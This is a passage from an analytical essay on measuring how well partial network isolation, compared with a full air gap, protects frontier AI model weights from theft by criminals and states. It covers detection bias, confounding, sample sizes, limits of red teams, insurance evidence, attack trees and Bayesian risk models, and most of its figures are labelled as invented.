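Suppose breaches happen evenly through a year and take three years to discover on average, with the same chance of discovery every day. A study that closed at the end of the year would record only about 15% of them. Checking again five years later would raise that to about 84%, but by then the organisations would have replaced much of the software the study was meant to assess.

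Missed breaches distort the estimate of retained protection only if researchers miss a larger share under some designs than others. They probably miss a larger share under air gaps, which are harder to monitor. If the share is the same under every design, C, P and A all shrink in proportion and the estimate stays the same. The table applies invented discovery rates to the base case.

| | C | P | A | Retained protection | Risk relative to air gap (P / A) |
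|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 80% | 35% | 20% | 75% | 1.75 |
| Half of all breaches discovered | 40% | 17.5% | 10% | 75% | 1.75 |
| Half discovered, but only a tenth behind the air gap | 40% | 17.5% | 2% | 59% | 8.75 |

In the last row, the air gap looks almost nine times as safe as the gateway, mostly because nobody noticed the breaches behind it.

### Who gets an air gap

Organisations don't choose their level of isolation at random. They put the strictest isolation around their most valuable assets, which also attract the strongest attackers. In this invented example, the air gap is safer against both kinds of attacker:

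| | Filtered gateway | Full air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that only criminals attack | 18 of 90 breached (20%) | 1 of 10 breached (10%) |
| Organisations that states attack | 6 of 10 breached (60%) | 36 of 90 breached (40%) |
| All organisations | 24 of 100 breached (24%) | 37 of 100 breached (37%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that air gaps make breaches more likely. Comparing organisations that face the same attackers would correct this error, but it requires knowing who attacked each one, including the attackers who failed.

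Researchers have found this problem in data on ordinary attacks. *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk*, a research review by Woods and Böhme (2021), shows how simple statistics can link higher security spending, or even installing updates, to more breaches. Once researchers account for threat and exposure, better security does help to explain which organisations avoid compromise. Matsukawa's *A Data-Driven View of Cyber Risk Structure*, on a vendor's study of 2,014 companies, similarly reports that companies with similar risk scores suffered very different amounts of damage, depending on how heavily attackers targeted them and how exposed they were. The full report, Trend Micro's *Cyber Risk Structure* (2026), associates these two factors together with differences of up to 3.3-fold.

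The bias can also favour air gaps. An owner who pays for an air gap probably also pays for good guards and careful staff vetting, and a raw comparison would include the protection from those measures in the air gap's effect. Without knowing which bias is larger, an analyst can't tell in which direction to correct the result.

### Too few organisations to compare

Even with perfect detection and fair comparisons, a study would need a large sample. Suppose 10% of air-gapped organisations and 20% of partially isolated ones suffer a breach in a given period. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the study's "power") while accepting a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The number of organisations they need in each group is roughly

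n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two breach rates, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. For breach rates of 10% and 20%, n is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196.

| Breach rate behind air gap | Breach rate under partial isolation | Organisations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 20% | 35% | About 135 |
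| 1% | 5% | About 280 |
| 85% | 90% | About 680 |

The study would therefore need about 400 organisations, far more than the number of frontier AI developers. That sample would be enough only to detect a difference between the two breach rates. Estimating retained protection also requires a third group, with ordinary connections. Even with 200 organisations in each group and base-case breach rates, the 95% confidence interval for retained protection would run from about 62% to 88%.

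Counting systems instead of companies would add less information than the larger sample implies, because systems at the same company share administrators, suppliers and habits, so a breach of one makes breaches of the others more likely. For example, ten developers with 20 protected systems each would supply 200 systems. If the correlation between systems at one company were 0.3 (an invented figure), those 200 would be only as informative as 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 30, independent systems.

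Waiting longer has a similar drawback. Twenty developers would take ten years to supply 200 developer-years of data, and attackers and defences would both change in that time. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of which security measures work, excluded studies from before 2017 because threats had changed so much, for instance with the spread of ransomware. It also warns against discounting older findings too heavily, since prompt updates and closing unneeded openings have been good advice for decades. The general advice to isolate valuable systems may be just as durable, but a breach rate measured before AI models could write exploits is weak evidence of the rate today.

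### What testers can't do

Red-team exercises avoid several of these problems, but the testers aren't a hostile state.

The most obvious difference between testers and the most capable attackers is budget. Ten testers working full time for twelve weeks at $200 an hour (invented figures) would cost $960,000, about a thousandth of the $1 billion that RAND assumes for the largest operations. A state can also wait several years for a recruit to rise to a useful position, and few owners would pay testers for that long.

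The law rules out other methods. A company can let testers attack its own network, but it can't consent on behalf of a supplier, a telephone company or an employee's family. RAND's list of attack vectors includes extortion, armed break-ins and military takeover. A tester could offer an employee a mock bribe, but the result wouldn't show how that employee would respond to a threat against a relative.

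Private testers also lack the most capable attackers' secret tools, and they can't imitate techniques they have never heard of. RAND included a small number of attack vectors because several experts testified that states had used them, although there was no public evidence. Testers from an intelligence agency might know such a technique, but every use risks exposing it, and the agency would probably classify the results.

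Organisers can make up for a secret tool that testers lack by giving them control of the gateway on the first day, but then the exercise no longer tests the boundary.

A developer's own government may be the hardest attacker to imitate, because no red team can rehearse a police raid with a court order. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, but warns that protecting weights would be much harder in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for operations at home.

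### Data on ordinary criminals

Far more data exists on ordinary crime than on the most capable attackers. Yet *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) reports that even insurers still lack enough past incidents to test their pricing models properly. In 2021 Woods and Böhme asked which security measures reduce harm and concluded that an answer was "unavailable based on current evidence".

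By 2024 the evidence had improved, mainly because insurers and security companies had begun to publish results from their own customers. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* combines 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven by academics, that linked security measures at real organisations to real incidents. These are some of the effects it reports:

| Measure or weakness | Association with incidents |
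|---|---|
| Hardening systems, for example by removing unneeded features | 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim |
| Strict control of administrator accounts | 2.92 times less likely to claim |
| Multi-factor authentication across the organisation | 1.44 times less likely to claim |
| Software that the vendor no longer supports | 3.69 times more likely to claim |
| Fortinet remote-access devices exposed to the internet | 3 times as likely to claim |
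| PulseSecure remote-access software | 2.6 times more likely to suffer a ransomware incident |
| Six basic measures together | Share of firms attacked in a year fell from 80% to 42% |

The Fortinet and PulseSecure results come closest of these to testing partial isolation, because such products control which outsiders can enter a network. The results fit the suspicion that an ordinary commercial gateway can be a serious weakness. But the studies compared firms that used these products with firms that did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

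The review's results have no category for network segmentation or air gaps, but this doesn't mean that these measures are ineffective. Researchers often collect data by scanning companies from the internet, which shows open ports and outdated web servers but not the barriers inside a network. Researchers tend to study what they can easily measure, which the review calls a searchlight effect.

The effect sizes are also confounded. The first three rows of the table come from Marsh, an insurance broker, which tested each measure separately. Firms that harden their systems probably do many other things well, so part of the 5.58 may reflect those. Another study in the review found that organisations with multi-factor authentication paid 69% of ransom demands, compared with 81% for those without it. Extra login checks don't help restore files, so the difference probably reflects generally better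 security. Size is another confounder. Among companies that host websites, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

Insurers' profits provide indirect evidence that security requirements help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that the best quarter of cyber insurers had loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) 29% lower than the market on average over eight years. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware surged. The paper attributes part of this to the security measures the better insurers demand and the advice they give, and part to careful choice of customers, which wouldn't make any customer safer. It also acknowledges that scholars are generally sceptical that insurers reduce harm. Loss ratios also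 can't isolate the effect of any single measure.

The insurers' main advantage is how many customers they have. One insurer found that 0.19% of firms running their own Microsoft mail servers made a claim, compared with 0.07% of firms using Google's cloud email. Detecting a difference that small requires about 14,000 firms in each group, by the same sample-size formula.

### Do these results apply to states?

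The best evidence on this question comes from a study of Google accounts, which *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* covers. A login check on the user's own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks, in which the attacker had chosen the victim. Targeted attacks therefore got through four times as often. States have far more resources than most people who break into email accounts, so their attacks would probably get through even more often.

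Attackers also differ in motive. A criminal who wants money can skip a hardened company and rob an easier one, so hardening may lower a company's risk even if the criminal could have got in. Much of the benefit measured among criminals may come from sending them elsewhere, and that part disappears when a state wants a model that only one company has.

Insurance data is also a poor record of spying. A claim requires a tangible loss, but someone who copies the weights leaves the original in place and the business running normally. The owner might never file a claim, even if the theft is the most damaging in the company's history.

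An analyst therefore shouldn't use the factor of 5.58, or any of the other factors, to estimate P for an OC4 or OC5 attacker. The order of priorities may apply to these attackers better than the numbers do, because closing unneeded openings removes routes for any attacker.

### Claims that no evidence could refute

Comparative data is scarce partly because of how people state security claims. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation could refute a claim that a measure is necessary for security.

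To refute the claim that no AI developer is secure without an air gap, somebody would have to find a developer that is secure without one. But being secure means that no breach will happen in the future, which nobody can observe. If a developer used a gateway for ten years without a breach, a defender of the claim could reply that the breach hadn't happened yet. Similarly, Herley mentions using the same six-letter, lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't refute the rule that such passwords are insecure.

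The opposite claim, that an air gap is sufficient for security, can be refuted by a single breach, such as Stuxnet. This asymmetry means that new attacks can always justify adding a measure, but no evidence can justify removing one. Herley considers the resulting waste most serious when a measure has recurring costs. An air gap has such costs because staff have to carry every update in by hand for as long as the system runs.

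Even the weaker claim that an air gap "improves" security is hard to disprove, because supporters could explain away a study that found no difference between air-gapped and partially isolated networks. Herley gives three such explanations, all of which are sometimes correct. The measure may be a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. Attackers may have found an easier route for now. Or the attack may be too rare for the study to detect a difference.

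Herley's own partial answer is to state in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. The claim then becomes

outcome with the measure, under the stated conditions > outcome without it, under the same conditions

where ">" means "better than". If the conditions hold and the outcomes are the same, the claim is wrong. For example, an owner might predict that testers with an OC3 budget, starting from the office network, will reach a dummy copy of the weights at most half as often behind an air gap as behind a gateway, in 200 one-month trials of each. That prediction could fail. Retained protection is a comparison of this kind, so evidence can in principle refute an estimate of it, provided the estimate names the attacker, the harm and the period.

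A claim about how well isolation stops an attacker can be tested only if its conditions are precise. Herley rejects "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" because nobody could ever establish that an attacker was motivated enough. RAND's tiers are better because they specify a budget, a number of people and a length of time. But the strongest tier, OC5, also assumes abilities years ahead of public knowledge, which no public experiment can reproduce. The comparison between partial isolation and a full air gap is therefore testable for the weaker tiers but, for now, practically untestable for OC5.

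Even a testable claim needs a good comparison group. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.74 in a before-and-after study of organisations that followed a set of security recommendations. But it acknowledges that the organisations' scores were bound to improve, because the recommended actions directly changed the measurements behind them. It suggests that future studies use matched organisations or a "stepped-wedge" design, in which every organisation eventually adopts the measure but at different times, so those still waiting serve as the comparison group. A utility that planned to replace the gateways at 40 plants with air gaps over four years could use a stepped-wedge design at little extra cost by choosing the order at random. It would learn how the change affects incidents caused by staff mistakes and common malware, but probably not how it affects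 attacks by states.

### Reporting rules and classified records

Compulsory reporting could reduce the secrecy, but the main US rule is late. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered organisations to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, proposed rules in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish them. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still under review on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

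Another set of rules would make federal contractors that handle sensitive government data report breaches within 72 hours. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that these rules were close to completion in October.

A separate law from 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share information about threats. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* notes that it never required anyone to report an incident. The law lapsed in October 2025, and Congress temporarily revived it the following month. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that it is due to expire again in December 2026 and that three dozen business groups want Congress to renew it for ten years.

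*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* describes the 2022 act as an opportunity to publish anonymised data for researchers. CISA has also improved its reporting form, which now records whether an incident involved malware, hacking, deception or an insider, and uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods. This would help researchers study how attackers get in, but incident reports cover only breaches that somebody noticed. To calculate a breach rate, researchers would also need to know how many similar organisations attackers tried and failed to breach, and how each one isolated its systems.

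None of these rules would require intelligence agencies to publish what they know about other states' operations. Pressure for a larger government role is growing. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI developers as a national security responsibility. An agency could help without revealing its sources by publishing rough counts of known attempts and successes against connected, partially isolated and air-gapped networks. Those counts would still omit foreign operations the agency had not detected.

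## How can separate estimates be combined into one comparison?

Without published counts of breaches at comparable networks, analysts have to calculate C, P and A (the attacker's chances against the connected, partially isolated and air-gapped systems) from estimates of the individual steps in an attack, mostly using attack trees and Bayesian networks.

### Attack trees

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and the individual actions at the bottom. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) describes the two kinds of "gate" that join them. An AND gate succeeds only if every step below it succeeds, while an OR gate needs just one. Here is a simple tree for stealing model weights from behind a filtered gateway:

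- Steal the weights (OR)
  - Use people, suppliers or physical access
  - Use the network (AND)
    - Break into the office network
    - Cross the gateway and take over the protected server
    - Send the weights out before anyone stops the transfer

Suppose the three network steps have a 75%, 40% and 50% chance of success, each if the earlier steps have worked. The network route then succeeds 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 15% of the time. At the OR gate, the attacker fails only if both routes fail. If the routes are independent and the other route has a 20% chance of success, the attacker's total chance of success is 1 − (0.80 × 0.85) = 32%.

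The type of boundary determines which steps are possible. An inward-only diode makes the last network step impossible if there is no other way out, and one impossible step makes the whole AND branch impossible. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) points out that an attacker who exploits a flaw in a firewall's software could change its rules. With a firewall, therefore, every step is possible, and the analyst has to estimate all three.

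Basic trees, as *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) defines them, also assume that adding a step to a successful attack never makes it fail. But if an attacker who has already planted malware then tries to bribe an engineer, the attempt may alert the defenders and lead them to find the malware.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can handle events that affect each other. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. A stolen administrator password, for example, can raise the chance of success on two routes at once. Analysts can enter new evidence, such as an alarm, and recalculate the probabilities of the other events.

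*Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) analyzes an example of a small company network. The attacker has a 79.9% chance of taking over the database server, mainly because the mail server is easy to compromise and provides a route to it. If a perfectly reliable alarm goes off on the mail server, the database's risk rises to 84.8%. Repairing the flaw that leads from the mail server to the database then cuts that risk to 24.2%. The last two figures fit the OR formula if the mail-server route works 80% of the time, since 1 − (0.758 × 0.20) is 0.848.

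The calculation shows how much closing one route can achieve, but the network and its probabilities are illustrative, and there is no fully separated version of the network to compare against.

### Published comparisons of network designs

The ideal study would test a firewall, a one-way link and a full air gap in the same model, but no published study appears to have done this. According to *How segmented is my network?* (2026), researchers have either compared flat networks with segmented ones during simulated attacks or rated different kinds of segmentation by security level, cost and complexity.

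*Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (2021) uses firewall rules from two real organisations, a university and a life-care provider, and vulnerability scan results from the university. A program called MulVAL turns the university's data into a graph of possible attacks. The study models the unsegmented network by replacing the segmentation rules with a single rule that allows all internal traffic, keeping everything else the same. This is a good way to choose a baseline for C. But the study measures the machines' exposure and the network's resistance to attack, not the probability of theft, and it doesn't include a one-way link or an air gap.

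Waterfall's *Top 20 Cyber Attacks on ICS* includes one-way gateways, though Waterfall sells them. It lists which of 20 attacks on a water treatment plant would be reliably defeated by typical defences of about 2003 to 2013, and which by a modern set. The modern set includes one-way gateways, strict control of removable drives and a better test system, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the gateways.

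### Official ratings for links between networks

Some governments have formal ways of rating the risk of connecting networks of different classification. The US Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) requires a risk decision for each link, covering the device, the data that crosses it and the surrounding network. A certified laboratory checks new technology, the National Security Agency conducts or oversees attempts to defeat it, and assessors test the link where it will operate. An advisory board also considers alternatives, including having no link, so in principle the process compares partial isolation with an air gap.

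DISA's *Defense Information System Network Connection Process Guide* (2023) explains how the department, whose networks DISA runs, rates a link by combining "Data Risk" and "Attack Risk". The requesting organisation's support office usually supplies most of the inputs, but the Defense Intelligence Agency rates the type of partner at the other end and DISA rates the threat from the network's other connections. The advisory board votes on the result and can change it. If site test results differ from what the draft assumed, the support office revises its rating. A working group can approve a link for up to three years, with annual reviews, if its rating falls within a set range or one step outside it.

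The risk model itself isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a rating one step higher means twice the risk or only slightly more.

Canada publishes more of its method. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Calculating robustness for boundary controls* (2019) has tables that give the required strength of a link, from RL1 to RL5, based on how much harm a breach would do and the lowest security clearance among users on the other side.

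| Protected network | Lowest clearance on the other side | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | Secret | RL2 to RL3 |
| Secret | None | RL4 |
| Top Secret | None | RL5 |
| Not classified, but a breach would do serious harm | None | RL4 |

The guide recommends the highest level in the range unless the owner has done a detailed threat assessment. RL5 prohibits sending unstructured data out of the more secret network, which would probably rule out a chatbot's ordinary answers.

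These levels are requirements, so they don't give the chance that an attacker gets through. But the guide does warn against overrating the protection of links in series. Suppose an RL3 link joins a Top Secret network to a Secret one, and an RL4 link joins the Secret network to an unclassified one. An attacker coming from the unclassified network has to cross both, yet the guide rates the pair at RL4 at best, below the RL5 that a direct link would need. Multiplying hypothetical failure rates of 10% for each link to get 1% would be wrong if the devices share a supplier or their controls interfere with each other.

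### A worked case

All figures in the next example are invented. A mid-tier attacker, roughly OC3 or OC4 on RAND's scale, has a 20% chance of stealing the weights through people, suppliers or physical access, whichever design the owner chooses. The attacker's chance of stealing them over the network route is 70% with the connected system, 15% under partial isolation and 5% behind the air gap. The 5% covers accidental connections, as well as malware on drives that staff use only because there is no approved link.

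If the two routes are independent, the total risks are

C = 1 − (0.80 × 0.30) = 0.76

P = 1 − (0.80 × 0.85) = 0.32

A = 1 − (0.80 × 0.95) = 0.24

The air gap removes 52 percentage points of risk and partial isolation removes 44, so partial isolation retains 44/52, or 85%, of the protection.

A top-tier attacker (OC5) has a 60% chance through the shared routes and does much better over the network:

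| | Connected | Partially isolated | Air-gapped | Retained protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-tier, network route | 70% | 15% | 5% | |
| Mid-tier, total risk | 76% | 32% | 24% | 85% |
| Top-tier, network route | 95% | 70% | 30% | |
| Top-tier, total risk | 98% | 88% | 72% | 38% |

The same gateway therefore retains most of the air gap's protection against one attacker and well under half against the other. But even the air gap leaves a 72% risk from OC5, the top-tier attacker, so an owner worried about OC5 would also have to address the shared routes.

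An owner who can't tell which of the two attackers to expect could give each a 50% chance. The average risk is then 87% with no isolation, 60% with partial isolation and 48% with a full air gap, so partial isolation retains 69% of the air gap's protection. Averaging the network and shared-route figures first would give 62%, which is wrong because it ignores that an attacker who is good at one route tends to be good at the other. A Bayesian network avoids this error by making the attacker's tier a cause of success on both routes. It can also be used to estimate which attacker was responsible for a theft. If someone steals the weights from the partially isolated system, the chance that it was the top-tier attacker rises from 50% to 73%.

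### Which input matters most?

Changing one input at a time for the mid-tier attacker gives these results:

| Input | Range | Retained protection | Extra risk compared with the air gap (P − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared routes | 5% to 50% | 85% throughout | 9.5 to 5 points |
| Network route, connected | 50% to 90% | 78% to 88% | 8 points throughout |
| Network route, partially isolated | 10% to 40% | 92% to 46% | 4 to 28 points |
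| Network route, air-gapped | 2% to 10% | 81% to 92% | 10.4 to 4 points |

The chance of getting through the partially isolated network matters far more than the other probabilities. The shared routes again cancel out of the ratio. An analyst should therefore spend most of a limited budget on testing the gateway.

Each input could come from a different kind of evidence:

| Input | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
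|---|---|---|
| Shared routes | Expert estimates, tests of guards and staff | Testers can't threaten or slowly recruit employees |
| Network route, connected | Red-team tests that start outside | Testers are weaker than states |
| Network route, partially isolated | The same tests against the gateway, transfer times, detection rates | Nobody knows which zero-days a state has |
| Network route, air-gapped | Automated leak tests, expert estimates, past malware | Owners may never notice a breach |

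Most of this evidence covers only part of an attack route, so the analyst has to estimate the rest. For example, RAND's estimate of 20% to 40% for OC3 and OC4 attackers covers only getting into an air-gapped network. If 30% of attackers get in, half of those reach the weights, and a third of those get the weights out, then 5% of attackers complete the whole route.

### Carrying ranges through

Analysts rarely know an input to the nearest percentage point, so a Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that FAIR, a framework for expressing cyber risk in money, uses this method.

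For the mid-tier attacker, if the three network inputs vary independently and every value in their ranges in the table is equally likely, the median retained protection is 70%, and 90% of results lie between 42% and 92%. The median is lower than the original 85% because the range for partial isolation, 10% to 40%, is centred on 25% instead of 15%. If tests established that 15% was right, retained protection would lie between 73% and 94% wherever the other two inputs fell within their ranges.

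Varying the inputs independently may be unrealistic, because an attacker with many zero-days would do better against all three designs. The analyst can instead sample the attacker's skill first and then choose inputs that fit it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

It is easy to count the same evidence twice when combining estimates. Suppose testers who start outside remove a dummy copy of the weights in 15% of trials. That figure already includes crossing the gateway. If the analyst multiplies it by a separate 40% chance of crossing the gateway, the estimate for the network route falls to 6% and estimated retained protection rises from 85% to 98%.

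Expert scores can also lead to double counting. RAND's scores already allow for attackers being deterred by the cost or the risk of being caught, so reducing them again for those reasons would make the attacker look too weak. Two experts who both rely on ESET's study of air-gap malware provide less information than two with separate experience. An infected USB drive should go under either the shared routes or the air-gapped network route, not both.

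The best safeguard when combining estimates is to write down where each one starts and ends, what it assumes about the attacker, and what evidence supports it. If one event affects several routes, as a compromised supplier might, the analyst should enter it once as a common cause.

It is just as easy to leave out an attack, such as one that needs both a person and a connection. For example, an insider might install malware that sends the weights out through the gateway. Suppose this attack has a separate 5% chance of success in the connected and partially isolated systems and no chance behind the air gap. Including it raises C to 77% and P to 35%, which lowers retained protection from 85% to 79%.

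### Do these models give guesses false precision?

Critics can fairly ask what a figure like 85% means if nobody has measured the inputs. Lemiesa, Pal and Siegel write in *AI on Small and Noisy Data Is Ineffective for ICS Cyber Risk* that data is also scarce for industrial systems. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* adds that models built on past data quickly become obsolete because attackers adapt.

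Adding detail to a model can make it look more scientific while introducing many more guesses. In a Bayesian network, an event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. *Identifying Adversarial Cyber-Activity in Operational Technology Environments Using Bayesian Networks* describes asking experts to estimate such probabilities because so little public data was available.

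Defenders of the models reply that an owner who chooses a gateway without a model is also guessing, but nobody can see or challenge those guesses. A model also shows which guesses affect the result most. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which uses a Bayesian network to estimate the harm from AI-assisted attacks, examines both the uncertainty in the total and how much each factor contributes to it.

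In the worked case, this can make a vague disagreement specific. Suppose the owner will accept up to 10 percentage points of extra risk for the convenience of a connection. With the other inputs unchanged, the gateway is acceptable if the mid-tier attacker's chance over the network is below 17.5%. If two experts estimate that chance at 8% and 15%, they don't need to settle their disagreement, because both figures support the gateway. If they estimate 15% and 30%, they need to test whether the chance is below 17.5%.

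The test may still be inconclusive. If sixteen independent attacks all failed, that would rule out a chance of success of 17.5% or more with 95% confidence. But if the true chance is 15%, all sixteen would fail only about 7% of the time. No private team could run a realistic test of a top-tier attacker's chances.

The defenders' reply is therefore convincing for comparing the inputs in the model, but it doesn't help with a route that everyone forgot or a range that is too narrow because the experts were overconfident. An analyst should publish the ranges and the assumptions behind them. For the mid-tier attacker, it is more honest to report "probably between 40% and 90%, depending mostly on the gateway" than 85%.
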